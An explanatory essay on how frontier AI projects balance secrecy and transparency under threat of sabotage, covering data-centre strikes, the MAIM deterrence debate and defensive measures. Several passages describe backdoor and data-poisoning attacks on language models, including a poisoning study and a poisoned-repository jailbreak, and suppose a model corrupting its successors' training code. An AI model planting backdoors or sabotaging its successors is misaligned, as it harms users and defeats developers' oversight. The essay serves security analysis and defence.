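# Secrecy and transparency in AI development under threat of sabotage

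## What do sabotage, secrecy and transparency mean in AI development?

A company that builds advanced artificial intelligence (AI) has to decide who may know what about its work. It keeps some information secret for commercial reasons and discloses some because customers, regulators or its own staff want evidence that its systems are safe. The decision is harder if the company expects somebody to damage its work. The information that lets an outsider check a project, such as the location of its computers, its training methods and its recent failures, can also help an attacker. Security measures against attackers may also prevent outsiders from checking the project.

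Most of the evidence on this subject concerns spying, theft and commercial secrecy, which companies, prosecutors and journalists have documented. Sabotage by one state to hold back another's advanced AI projects is so far mainly a prediction.

### Building a frontier model, and where damage can enter

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. It is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called the model weights. During training, an algorithm repeatedly measures the network's errors on examples and adjusts the weights to reduce them. Anyone who copies the finished weights has the model. The computing power, data and specialised labour for a leading system now cost hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

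The computing takes place in data centres. Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* (2026) reports that the Project Rainier site in Indiana, which serves the AI company Anthropic, runs the equivalent of about 471,000 high-end processors and draws an estimated 751 megawatts. Racks of chips that consume more than 100 kilowatts need liquid cooling. An attacker can therefore stop the chips without reaching them, by disrupting their power or cooling. A country that cannot make its own chips also depends on foreign suppliers, who can cut it off.

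In pre-training, a network learns from a huge body of text and other data, much of it public. Post-training then shapes the model's behaviour with smaller datasets, such as sample answers and human ratings of its replies. Anybody can put text on a public website and hope that a developer collects it. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, describe a security researcher, "Pliny the Liberator", who placed malicious text in public code repositories that the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 was trained on, which gave users a way past its safeguards. They also cite work by Anthropic researchers in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor (a hidden behaviour triggered by a particular cue) in models with 600 million to 13 billion weights. But an outsider cannot be sure that the text will survive the developer's filters. Post-training data come mostly from private sources, so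 tampering with them usually takes an insider, who can study the filters first.

The training code is another weak point, because a planted bug can slow the work and look like an accidental one. Crude damage to the weights is easier to notice. Developers save copies throughout training and record the model's error at each one, so a sudden loss of quality stands out. Banerjee and Aarne worry more about an attacker training a corrupted model elsewhere and swapping it for the real one.

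Before release, the developer tests the model for ordinary competence and for dangerous capabilities, such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons. It may also use the model inside the company, which is called internal deployment. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) warns that a rogue employee, or the model itself, could corrupt the data, tests or training code that the model helps produce for its successors. Such damage can persist in later models. After release, some developers train on user feedback, and attackers could corrupt this training by giving bad answers high ratings.

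### Sabotage, espionage, theft and accident

Sabotage is deliberate damage to an AI project's hardware, software, data, models or staff, meant to stop, slow or corrupt it. Espionage is secretly obtaining information about a project. It may later lead to theft or sabotage, but it may also reassure a rival that there is nothing to fear. Theft is taking something of value, though stealing digital goods leaves the owner's copy intact. An accident may do as much harm as sabotage, but nobody intends it.

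Sabotage can be hard to tell from negligence because intent is hard to observe. *Defining Insider Threats*, guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), lists noncompliance with maintenance or IT procedures as a form of sabotage and ignoring messages to install security patches as negligence. The same neglected update could be either, depending on what the employee intended.

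Security engineers also distinguish between a system's confidentiality, integrity and availability. Espionage and theft breach confidentiality. Sabotage attacks integrity, by corrupting the system, or availability, by stopping it. Banerjee and Aarne use "model sabotage" more narrowly, for attacks that make a model less capable, and "model subversion" for attacks that make it serve the attacker's ends. Both are sabotage in the broad sense, but subversion is harder to detect because a subverted model may perform well on ordinary tests.

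The evidence from recent cases is spread unevenly across these categories. In October 2026, US prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room, according to The Times of Israel's *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI employee accused of bugging company conference room* (2026). This is alleged espionage, and OpenAI said it had no indication that the employee had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. SC Media's *Ex-Google employee indicted for AI trade secret theft* describes a theft case, in which prosecutors accused a former Google engineer of copying information about the company's supercomputing data centres to a personal account while covertly working for Chinese firms.

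The case closest to sabotage is that of ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, which sued a former intern for allegedly tampering with code during a model-training project in June and July 2024. According to TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024), the company attributed the tampering to the intern's dissatisfaction with how resources were allocated, sought 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) in damages, and said that its official projects were unaffected. The South China Morning Post (2024) reported that ByteDance also dismissed rumours of more than 8,000 affected processors and losses in the tens of millions of dollars as exaggerated. These claims all come from ByteDance, and Insurance Journal's *China's ByteDance Seeks $1.1M in Damages From Ex-Intern in AI Breach Case* (2024) traces the central allegation to an internal company memo.

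Not all writers classify hostile acts in the same way. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe a ladder of escalation from espionage through covert sabotage and open cyberattack to strikes on data centres, and they put the theft of weights on the same rung as covert attacks on training. They also observe that training runs are unpredictable even without bugs, which makes sabotage harder to detect. A disappointing model may be the result of an attack, a mistake or bad luck. Attribution, which means establishing who caused a failure and whether they meant to, may therefore have to begin before anyone knows whether there is a culprit.

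### Who might attack

Rival states have the greatest means to sabotage AI development, and Banerjee and Aarne consider them the most likely to attack the integrity of AI systems. These states have money, skill and a record of sabotaging other sensitive technology, although the risk of exposure and retaliation restrains them. Banerjee and Aarne still think state attacks to degrade models are unlikely at current levels of AI capability, but they expect this to change as AI becomes central to weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that any state that bids for AI dominance already faces the threat of sabotage, a condition they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

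States at war have already attacked data centres, but not with the stated aim of stopping AI development. Iranian drones struck two Amazon sites in the United Arab Emirates on 1 March 2026, and a third, in Bahrain, was damaged. Iran's Revolutionary Guard said that the centres supported enemy intelligence work, according to The News International's *AI data centres become new frontline in modern warfare* (2026). In October 2026 Ukrainian drones disabled three data centres of the Russian internet company Yandex, in retaliation for Russian strikes on Ukrainian ones. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine's Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* predicts some setback to Russian AI, because the sites housed supercomputers whose American-designed chips Russia cannot easily replace. These attacks are good evidence that data centres are vulnerable, but weaker evidence that a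 state would strike one to stop the development of an AI model.

Insiders can carry out sabotage without missiles. They include employees, contractors and suppliers, who may act from a grievance, from conviction or for a foreign intelligence service. They also include senior executives, who Banerjee and Aarne point out can often override security controls and influence internal reviews. Shutting out everyone except a company's leadership therefore leaves that risk in place. Both *AI Integrity* and *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* also count AI models as possible saboteurs, because a model might develop aims that its developer did not intend.

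Activists have so far done little damage. In July 2026 the Dutch branch of the climate movement Extinction Rebellion threw rubber balls full of hydrogen peroxide, acetic acid, salt and paint at the foundations of an Amsterdam data centre, hoping to corrode the steel inside the concrete. The Russian outlet CNews reported in *Стройплощадку дата-центра Microsoft закидали «бомбочками» с кислотой, чтобы ускорить коррозию арматуры* (2026) that the builder, Pure DC, said work continued unaffected. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) suggests that a hostile state could amplify such discontent through information campaigns, in which case local protest and foreign sabotage would be hard to tell apart.

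Banerjee and Aarne leave criminals off their list of leading threats because criminals have less reason to corrupt a model than to steal one or demand a ransom. For theft, by contrast, *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), from the American research organisation RAND, considers attackers ranging from opportunistic criminals to well-funded states. OpenAI also plans for a wide range of threats, and Quinn's *Saudi OpenAI employee charged with bugging ChatGPT owner's headquarters* quotes a company statement that names insiders, cybercriminals and nation states.

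### Concealment, hardening and dispersal

Concealment means hiding a project's existence, location, progress or methods from a possible attacker. It is often partial. For example, Pure DC says it has leased out the whole Amsterdam site but does not name the tenant. Dutch media have reported that the tenant is Microsoft.

Hardening means making a target more resistant to physical attack, intrusion or corrupted insiders. OpenAI did this on a small scale when it put a camera in the conference room where it had found the recording device. Dispersal spreads work over several sites, systems or teams so that no single attack stops it. It helped Amazon's customers after the strikes in the Gulf, when most of them resumed operations in other regions from backups or copies. Amazon could not recover data stored only at two of the damaged sites.

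Of these measures, only concealment withholds information by definition. A company can announce that it guards its buildings and keeps backups, but it will probably want to hide the details, so hardening and dispersal also tend to create new secrets.

Secrecy covers any withholding of information, not only concealment from an attacker. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that developers have incentives to keep important information proprietary whether or not anyone threatens them. Secrecy also operates inside a company through compartmentalisation, which gives each person only the information their task requires. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) treats it as the central principle for protecting a developer's methods, because methods exist in code, documents, conversations and people's heads, and so cannot be secured in one place.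 The stricter forms of compartmentalisation reduce productivity.

### Transparency has two dimensions

Transparency means giving people information they can use to understand or check a project. Developers can differ both in what they disclose and in who receives it, and the labels "open" and "closed" don't separate these two differences.

The information a developer might disclose varies greatly in how useful it is to an attacker. The location of a large data centre is hard to hide in any case. RAND calls weights the "crown jewels" of a developer's work, and publishing them gives others the model itself. Disclosing methods can save a competitor years of effort. An intruder who knows a site's security design knows what to avoid. Outsiders most need the results of capability and safety tests, and reports of incidents, to judge whether a system is dangerous.

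The possible audiences include the public, regulators, outside evaluators, the firm's own staff and a rival state. Staff can be a project's best-informed critics, but its secrets can also get out through them. Geo News' *FBI arrests Saudi national working at OpenAI over covert recording device* (2026) mentions that in October 2026 OpenAI defended its dismissal of three safety researchers, whom it accused of violating its policies on sensitive information.

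The table takes two kinds of information and suggests what each audience might reasonably receive.

| Information | Public | Regulator | Outside evaluator | Firm's own staff | Rival state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A data centre's security plan | Only that a plan exists | Enough to check it, preferably on site | Nothing, unless the task is a security audit | The parts that each guard or engineer needs | Nothing |
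| The result of a dangerous-capability test | The main finding, without harmful detail | The full result | The full result, and the means to repeat the test | Full details for those who handle safety and release | Perhaps the main finding, without methods |

These entries are judgements, and several are open to dispute, but the contrast between the rows is clearer. Almost all the value of a security plan lies in details that few people need, such as camera positions or network layout. A dangerous-capability result is of little use until it reaches people who can act on it, many of whom work outside the company.

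Even so, the test result carries some risk. If it shows that a model can find unknown flaws in software, the public learns of the danger, but thieves also learn that the weights are worth stealing, and a rival state may learn that it is falling behind. This is the transparency–security trade-off, in which enough information to show that a project meets its obligations may also help an attacker.

### A developer finds a serious fault

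Suppose a developer has used a new model inside the company for two months, partly to write code for training the next model. It has also given the new model to a few customers. A tester then discovers that whenever a certain phrase appears in a file, the model inserts a subtle security hole into the code it writes. Nobody yet knows the cause, which might be poisoned data from the internet, a corrupt employee or an accident of training.

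Investigators need to know everything. If the developer tells the whole staff, it may warn the culprit, who can then destroy evidence. If it tells only a few people, other engineers will keep using the model, and someone who noticed a related oddity last month will not realise it matters.

Outside evaluators could check whether the fault is real and whether a proposed repair works. They would need access to the model and the trigger phrase, and each additional person who knows the phrase might leak it. Without outside evaluators, the developer's own testers, who missed the fault for two months, will decide when it is fixed.

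A regulator could warn other developers whose models may have learned from the same data. Incident rules may require a report anyway, but the report would be worth stealing. Customers have the most urgent need to know, because they may already be running unsafe code. Banerjee and Aarne imagine a much larger version of this problem, in which a developer discovers a backdoor nine months after release and its users have to replace years of software because they can no longer tell good code from bad. Delay therefore puts customers at risk, but if the developer publishes the phrase before it has a repair, anyone can use it against them.

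If a developer publicly warns of a fault, a rival state will probably hear about it. If the rival planted the fault, it learns that the attack worked and that the developer has noticed. If it did not, it might conclude that the project has stalled and is less of a threat, or that the developer is losing control of a powerful system and somebody ought to stop it.

The developer can tell different audiences different things. It could order staff to stop using the model, give evaluators the phrase, report the severity of the fault to the regulator, tell customers which code to check, and keep the phrase from the public until the repair is ready. Each audience would then have to trust the developer about the information it could not see, while the developer does not know whether one of its own people is responsible.

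## How credible is the threat of sabotage?

The best-known case for expecting states to sabotage one another's AI projects is the MAIM argument in *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (a former chief executive of Google) and Alexandr Wang (a technology executive). The paper both predicts what states will do and recommends how they should manage the result. A developer deciding how much to hide mainly needs to know whether the prediction is right.

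### The argument for mutual sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues define superintelligence as AI that is vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. They expect that if only one state had it, that state would gain economic and military power no rival could match, and they compare the gap to the one between the Spanish conquistadors and the Aztecs.

A rival would therefore fear a successful bid for superintelligence. It would also fear a failed one, because a state that lost control of such a system could endanger every other country. The rival does not need to work out which outcome is more likely, since either would threaten its survival. A developer cannot fully reassure a rival by proving that its system is safe, because the proof would ease the fear of an accident but not the fear of a powerful system under the developer's firm control.

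On the proposed ladder of escalation, the rival could start with espionage to learn what the project is doing and where it is vulnerable. It could then use hackers or recruited insiders to covertly sabotage a training run so that the finished model performs poorly. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, is usually cited as the precedent. If covert methods failed, the rival could launch open cyberattacks on the data centre's computers, power or cooling, and after that it could physically attack the building. Each step is harder to deny than the one before and more likely to provoke retaliation.

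The authors call this the default condition because they think it needs no treaty. Training a frontier model takes huge, expensive facilities that are easy to find and slow to replace, and rivals have several ways to disrupt them. Burying the facilities would not remove the threat, because an underground site still depends on power, software and staff. A state considering a bid for dominance should therefore expect its rivals to disable the project before it is finished, and may decide not to try. Their Time article, *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, is more cautious and says the world may soon enter such a condition.

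The name MAIM echoes Mutual Assured Destruction (MAD), in which neither nuclear power attacks because the other could still destroy it in return. Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that the comparison gets the logic backwards, because MAD kept the peace by ensuring that neither side could gain from striking first, whereas MAIM requires each side to stay ready to strike first.

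### Would a state carry out the threat?

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney list the conditions that made nuclear deterrence effective. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, and the victim can see it coming and knows who launched it. Enough of the victim's weapons would survive for it to retaliate, and they would almost certainly get through. The weapons do not launch on their own, and both sides understand all of this.

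AI development offers few of these assurances. Capabilities grow in small steps, so a rival may never see a single step that justifies an attack. A cyberattack may interrupt a project without ending it, and the victim can rebuild a destroyed data centre or move its training elsewhere. Wildeford and Delaney also doubt that governments believe strongly enough in superintelligence to risk a war over it.

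Defenders of MAIM replied in the comments under the article that states could agree on a clearer line, such as treating it as a provocation to run thousands of AI systems that do AI research without people. Such a programme would probably take months to produce results, which would give rivals time to notice and disrupt it. A clearer line would help, but a developer might automate its research gradually, and a rival would still have to decide when to act. The rival would also have to know what was happening inside the project, which AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) considers harder than the MAIM proposal acknowledges.

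Soon after *Superintelligence Strategy* appeared, three RAND researchers argued in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) that the threat was not credible. As Mazarr restates their case, neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Neither could trust its intelligence enough to start a war based on it, and there is no obvious threshold for when to attack. The threat might not even slow the race, because a state that reached superintelligence before being attacked could then prevent the attack.

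The RAND researchers also warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side would watch the other with near-paranoid intensity and misread what it saw. This warning is hard to reconcile with their claim that the threat is not credible, since nobody needs to fear an attack that no sensible government would order. Both can be true if leaders who would reject an attack after calm reflection might still order one in a panic. In that case, MAIM would be dangerous as well as a poor deterrent.

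Fear of retaliation should restrain an attacker on the upper steps of the ladder. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the 2018 US nuclear posture review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. CSIS's *Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare* proposes that Washington declare it will treat an attack on critical American companies' assets as an attack on the United States. But threats of retaliation work less well against covert sabotage, because the victim has to know that an attack took place and who was behind it. The objection about hundreds of targets also applies mainly to physical strikes, since an insider can corrupt an important training run without hitting hundreds of buildings. The critics therefore make a stronger case against missile strikes than against covert sabotage.

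In *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI policy, doubts that quiet tampering could stop a large training run for long, since developers keep backups. He expects human saboteurs to become less effective as AI systems take over more of the work and the error checking. He also notes that states have often failed to act even on clearer threats. North Korea, for example, built nuclear weapons after betting correctly that nobody would escalate far enough to stop it.

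Much therefore depends on what leaders believe about AI. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash developed a framework of the variables that make preventive war more or less likely and applied it to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can match or exceed human abilities. A state could start such a war to deny a rival the advantages of AGI or to secure them for itself. Burdette and Demelash conclude that the race does make war more likely "if people believe in powerful AI", as Clark (2025) puts it in *Import AI 430*.

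RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, which appears to summarise the same research, suggests that uncertainty about what AGI will do might put especially strong pressure on leaders to act. But that uncertainty might also discourage them from taking great risks while the danger remains vague and distant.

Mazarr thinks the calmer outcome is more likely because he expects superintelligence to emerge through many small advances, unevenly across fields, with no single moment that gives one country a decisive lead. He adds that most reports on Chinese official thinking suggest that experts there do not see such a moment approaching. But he accepts that beliefs could change, and some people already take the idea of preventive strikes seriously. At least one analyst has argued that, in an extreme case, the US government should consider attacking the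 data centres behind a Chinese AGI project before it succeeds.

### How much time would strikes buy?

A state willing to strike would still have to consider what it would gain. One quantitative model estimates how long destroying computing hardware would delay the United States and China in developing superintelligence. It measures progress in "effective compute", the amount of hardware multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that run on it. If a new algorithm gets the same result from half the computation, the same chips provide twice as much effective compute. The model sets the amount of effective compute needed for superintelligence and forecasts when each country would reach it. It then removes hardware from the forecast and calculates the delay.

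Attacks on the largest data centres alone achieve little in the model, even if they destroy 90 per cent of a country's computing power, because the supply of new chips is growing so fast. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country has 100 units of computing power and will receive another 100 next year and 200 the year after. An attack that destroys 90 units leaves it with 10. If the deliveries continue, it has 110 units after one year instead of 200, and 310 after two years instead of 400, which is more than three-quarters of its planned capacity.

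Attacks on the few factories that make and package advanced chips do much more damage, and the longest delay they cause is nearly ten times as long. They work best early, before the country has installed the chips it needs, but that is also when the attacker has the least evidence that an attack is necessary. Attacks on factories and data centres together remain effective for longer. The attacker delays the project most by repeatedly destroying new hardware as it arrives.

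The model suggests delays of roughly one to five years, but none of its scenarios produces a delay of more than three years if the attack comes in the final year before superintelligence.

The victim could also recover faster by concentrating its remaining computing power in its leading developer. In the model, the government can nearly cancel the effect of a combined attack on data centres and factories by giving that developer nine-tenths of the surviving and newly built computing power. After an attack on factories alone, the developer might end up with more computing power than it would have had in peacetime.

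Several of the model's assumptions favour the victim. It assumes someone will pay to rebuild on the original schedule, although investors and insurers may not want to finance facilities that could also be attacked. It leaves out attacks on a project's staff or methods. It also relies on forecasts of how quickly AI will speed up its own improvement. If software progress is slower than forecast, the loss of chips would matter more. These delays are better read as rough orders of magnitude than as predictions.

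The model has several dozen targets, well below the hundreds in the RAND commentary. The two figures probably measure different things, since an attacker might have to hit several halls or grid connections at one site. Even several dozen targets would be too many for a strike that a government hoped to present as limited. In the model, the task is even harder for China, which would have to attack more sites at a greater distance. China would also cut off much of its own supply of advanced chips if it destroyed the factories that supply American firms.

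A delay of a year or two could still help a country that is only slightly behind. Wildeford and Delaney put China about six months behind the United States when they wrote. But the victim would probably spend that time racing to win, with its government's full support and at better-protected sites. A rival that attacked because it feared an American superintelligence might end up facing one that the Pentagon controlled.

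### Attacks that have already happened

The clearest cases of physical attack on data centres come from the war in the Gulf. According to Bisnow's *Iranian Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers*, Iran damaged three Amazon sites in a barrage launched the day after American and Israeli strikes killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Amazon reported structural damage and disrupted power (Fortune, 2026). RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* attributes the damage in Bahrain to debris from a nearby strike.

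The Iranian drone strikes interrupted banking, payments and other services, according to Kahn (2026). They also knocked out two of the three groups of data centres that make up Amazon's cloud region in the Emirates. The Uptime Institute, an industry body, called this the first confirmed military attack on a giant cloud provider, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE*.

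Iran does not appear to have been targeting AI development, and even the Revolutionary Guards' claim that the Amazon data centres supported enemy intelligence work is doubtful. *Why Iran targeted Amazon data centers*, in the Cobb County Courier, cites researchers at the legal journal Just Security, who noted that US government and military data would need special authorisation to be stored there. The US military does run an unclassified version of Anthropic's model Claude on Amazon's cloud, so Iran may have associated Amazon with military AI. But the military is using a finished model, and nobody has shown that the damaged sites were training a frontier one.

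The other recent cases also had different aims. Ukraine was retaliating against Russia when it hit Yandex's data centres, Extinction Rebellion was protesting about the climate, and the alleged bugging at OpenAI was espionage. Only ByteDance's claim against its former intern involves deliberate interference with a model's training.

The strikes in the Gulf weaken one argument against MAIM. Wildeford and Delaney had written that governments consider missile attacks on data centres unacceptable, and Iran has now carried out something very close to one. But Iran struck commercial buildings during a war, in countries without nuclear weapons. A peacetime strike by China on Texas, or by the United States on Inner Mongolia, would be a much more serious decision.

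Any such attack would be hard to stop once it began. CSIS observes that technology companies have no armies or air defences and that data centres cannot move. The Modern War Institute at West Point says some larger data centres use up to 5 million gallons of water a day, so an attacker could also look for weak points in their water supply.

### Poisoned training data

Physical attacks leave obvious damage, but an attacker may prefer to corrupt a model without anybody noticing. The figure of 250 malicious documents comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities. They trained 72 language models from scratch in four sizes, the largest with 13 billion weights. They gave the larger models more text, as is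 normal practice. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training data and repeated each version of the experiment three times.

The documents were meant to plant a backdoor that made the model produce gibberish in response to a trigger phrase. The researchers tested for it by comparing the perplexity of the model's output with and without the trigger. Perplexity is a standard measure that rises as text becomes less predictable, and an increase of 50 was enough to make the text noticeably worse.

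Souly and colleagues found that a backdoor's success depended on the number of poisoned documents in the training data and hardly at all on their percentage. With 250 documents, the backdoor worked in models of every size, and the increase in perplexity exceeded 200 by the end of training, but 100 were not enough. The 250 documents worked about as well in the largest model as in the smallest, though they made up only 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's training text. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make the largest models the hardest to poison.

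The researchers also planted a backdoor that made an existing model switch from English to German, and its success again depended on how many poisoned examples the model was trained on. They found the same pattern when they poisoned post-training data to make a model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor, but the speed varied in ways they could not explain.

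The study has limits as evidence about state sabotage. Frontier models are much larger than 13 billion weights, and nobody knows whether the pattern continues at their size. The researchers put the poisoned documents into the training data themselves, so they did not test whether an outsider could get them past a developer's filters. The behaviours they planted were also simple, and a backdoor that makes a model write subtly insecure code might need many more examples or might not survive later training.

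This kind of attack would not necessarily slow a project down either. The poisoned models worked normally without the trigger, so their developer could have built the next model on schedule. The experiment shows that a small amount of bad data can make a model untrustworthy. A state that wanted to delay its rival would have to degrade the model's general abilities, and developers are more likely to notice that during training.

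### What is documented, feasible or only argued

Theft, spying and wartime attacks on data centres are documented, though some of the spying cases are still allegations. There is at least one plausible example of tampering by a disgruntled insider, in ByteDance's lawsuit. Any large developer should plan for these threats now, whatever it thinks of superintelligence.

Researchers have shown that data poisoning is feasible in AI models of moderate size. The attacks in the Gulf show that cheap drones can disable a modern data centre. Neither result shows that a state could hold back a leading AI project for long. The best available evidence on that question comes from a model with uncertain inputs, which suggests that a very large attack would delay such a project by a few years at most.

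Only argument so far supports the central prediction of MAIM, that states will sabotage rivals to stop them from reaching superintelligence. Covert tampering is the most plausible method on the escalation ladder, because it costs little and the attacker can deny it. A peacetime missile strike on another nuclear power's data centres seems unlikely unless leaders become convinced that a decisive breakthrough is close. No cases of such sabotage are known, but this is weaker evidence against tampering than against missile strikes, because a developer could mistake tampering for an ordinary malfunction.

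## Why would a threatened project hide, harden or disperse its work?

A project that expects an attack can hide, but its government could instead threaten to retaliate or try to convince rivals that they have nothing to fear. Karl Mueller, a political scientist at RAND, compares these options in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025). He considers preventive attacks, which a state launches to stop a rival from gaining a new capability. He groups the ways to avert them into three categories: protect, threaten and reassure.

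### Protect, threaten or reassure

Protection makes an attack look unlikely to succeed and limits the damage if one happens. The owner pays for most of it in advance, even if no attack ever comes, and some security measures slow down the work they protect. Mueller adds that an AI project has many weak points, from its power supply to its staff. Guarding only some of them may achieve little, because the attacker can target the others. He also counts pre-emption as a form of protection. This means destroying a rival's means of attack before the rival can use them, which could start the war the defender wanted to avoid.

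Threats of retaliation deter attackers by making the consequences of an attack look too severe. They can be cheaper than protection for a country like the United States, which already maintains a large military, but they are hard to make believable. Threatening to damage the attacker's AI projects in return may not deter a state that is losing the race, since it might gladly sacrifice its own weaker projects to damage the leader's. The defender therefore has to threaten something worse, which the attacker may doubt it would carry out. Mueller notes that placing possible targets near civilians can make escalation look more likely. Hendrycks and colleagues instead recommend putting data centres in remote areas, so that an attack would not hit cities.

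The United States has no clear policy of this kind for AI, according to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda that proposes one. Under its proposal, officials would work from a detailed and largely classified plan, while the public and foreign governments would see a short declaration. The declaration would be deliberately less specific, because a rival that knows exactly which act will trigger retaliation can safely do anything short of it.

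Retaliation also requires knowing who was responsible for an attack. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes seven games, run between June 2025 and April 2026, in which players acting as government policymakers faced a Chinese influence campaign that escalated to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. The players struggled to establish who was responsible in time to respond. The scenario was fictional, but the games suggest that even a physical attack may be hard to attribute if it comes amid genuine protests.

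Reassurance makes leaving the project alone more attractive to rivals. A government could share technology, open its projects to inspection or deliberately leave its data centres exposed, so that rivals know they could punish it for misusing AI. Mueller warns that rivals will judge a state more by its actions than its promises. He expects reassurance to work better with other countries than between the United States and China, at least in the near term. He also allows that China may not want to attack at all, because it might prefer to let American firms do the expensive work and then copy them, which would require espionage more than sabotage.

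Protecting projects, reassuring rivals and threatening retaliation can undermine one another. A state cannot make its projects both as safe as possible and vulnerable enough to reassure its rivals, and openness that reassures a rival may also show it where to strike. A company has fewer options. It cannot threaten a foreign state with retaliation or promise how its own government will use AI, but it can protect its own work. This is a large part of why a threatened developer turns to secrecy and security.

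### When an attack pays

Hiding a project can deter an attack by lowering its chance of success. An attack is worthwhile if its chance of success multiplied by its value to the attacker is greater than its cost. Suppose that stopping a project is worth 100 to a rival, and that a missile strike costs 30 and has a 0.8 chance of success against a known site. The strike is worth 80 on average, which is 50 more than it costs.

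Now suppose the developer hides the site among five equally likely ones, and the rival can strike only one. The chance of success falls to a fifth of 0.8, or 0.16. The rival's expected gain from a strike is now 16 and its loss is still 30, so the strike is no longer worthwhile.

A cyberattack that costs 2 would still be worthwhile, because the expected gain of 16 is eight times its cost. The rival needs only a 2 per cent chance of success to break even, compared with 30 per cent for the missile strike. Three equally likely sites would be enough to deter the missile strike, but the developer would need more than forty to deter the cyberattack. Concealment therefore deters costly attacks better than low-cost ones. Mueller argues more generally that a poor chance of success gives an attacker little reason to hold back if the attack costs almost nothing. Help Net Security describes poisoning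 a rival's training data as a low-cost method.

Even this example overstates the benefit of concealment, because it assumes that hiding the building hinders a hacker as much as a missile crew. A hacker with an engineer's password may not need to know where the building is, in which case the chance of success would stay at 0.8.

Attacks that take few resources are also hard to prevent with threats or reassurance. To deter the cyberattack on the hidden site, a threat of retaliation would have to add at least 14 to the attacker's expected losses. If the attacker sees only a one-in-ten chance of being identified, the punishment would have to inflict a loss of 140, which is more than the 100 it hoped to gain by stopping the project. Reassurance would have to reduce that gain from 100 to 12.5.

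The calculation treats the value of the attack as fixed, though a rival that notices the hiding may become more alarmed. It also considers only one decision by one side. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, uses game theory to study the moves of competing states together, and finds that shared dangers, such as misuse of AI or its spread to others, could create conditions for cooperation.

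### Active defence

Active defence stops an attack before it reaches its target. Radar and interceptors are used against missiles and drones, while security staff and software monitor networks and expel hackers. A company can pay for network monitoring, but it has to rely on a government for air defence. Hendrycks and colleagues say that nothing can currently protect an above-ground data centre from hypersonic missiles. Slower drones are easier to shoot down, but their debris can still cause damage. Help Net Security reports that debris from a downed drone damaged Amazon's site in Bahrain.

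Air defences do not protect against a corrupt employee or a poisoned document, but they require little secrecy. The project would not tell the public where the interceptors are or which approaches they fail to cover, but evaluators could still test its models as before. Network monitoring affects staff more, since a system for detecting spies also records what honest employees read and whom they contact.

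### Concealment and deception

Deception goes further than concealment by supplying false information, for instance through decoy sites. Large data centres are hard to hide, and many of their addresses are already known. After the strikes in the Gulf, Iran's Revolutionary Guard issued a target list naming dozens of facilities run by Microsoft, Google and other American firms (Balents, 2026, *The Infrastructure of AI Is a Weapon Now. The Policy Isn't Ready*).

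A developer has a better chance of hiding which of several known sites is running its most important training. This resembles the example of the five sites, which are equally likely targets only if they look alike to a spy. The developer may therefore have to keep less important buildings drawing similar amounts of power. It also has to stop its staff from talking, which means telling fewer of them what is going on.

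Concealment works best against outsiders who must work out what to target. It is weak against an insider who already knows what to target, and useless against someone who plants bad text on public websites for any developer to collect.

Of the four measures, concealment hinders outside oversight the most. A regulator cannot ask about a training run it has never heard of, and an evaluator cannot test a model whose existence the developer denies. Deception is worse than silence, because false records that mislead a foreign intelligence service may also mislead a regulator. Anyone who discovers them then has reason to doubt the developer's other statements, including those about safety.

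### Hardening

Hardening means different things for different targets. Mueller contrasts protecting a building from a missile, software from a hacker, and an employee from assassination or corruption. Money spent on one does little for the others, since thick concrete walls, for example, do not keep out a hacker who has stolen a password.

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes a design for data centres that run finished models rather than train them. The design is meant to withstand attackers working for the most capable states. It divides the system into separate parts, so that an intruder who enters one cannot easily reach the rest. It also uses data diodes, which let information pass in only one direction, and formal methods, which are mathematical techniques for proving that software does what its designers specified. RAND says that developers could build such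 centres today with proven technology, and recommends them for national security and emergency response. The centres would protect against theft and tampering, but a missile could still destroy them.

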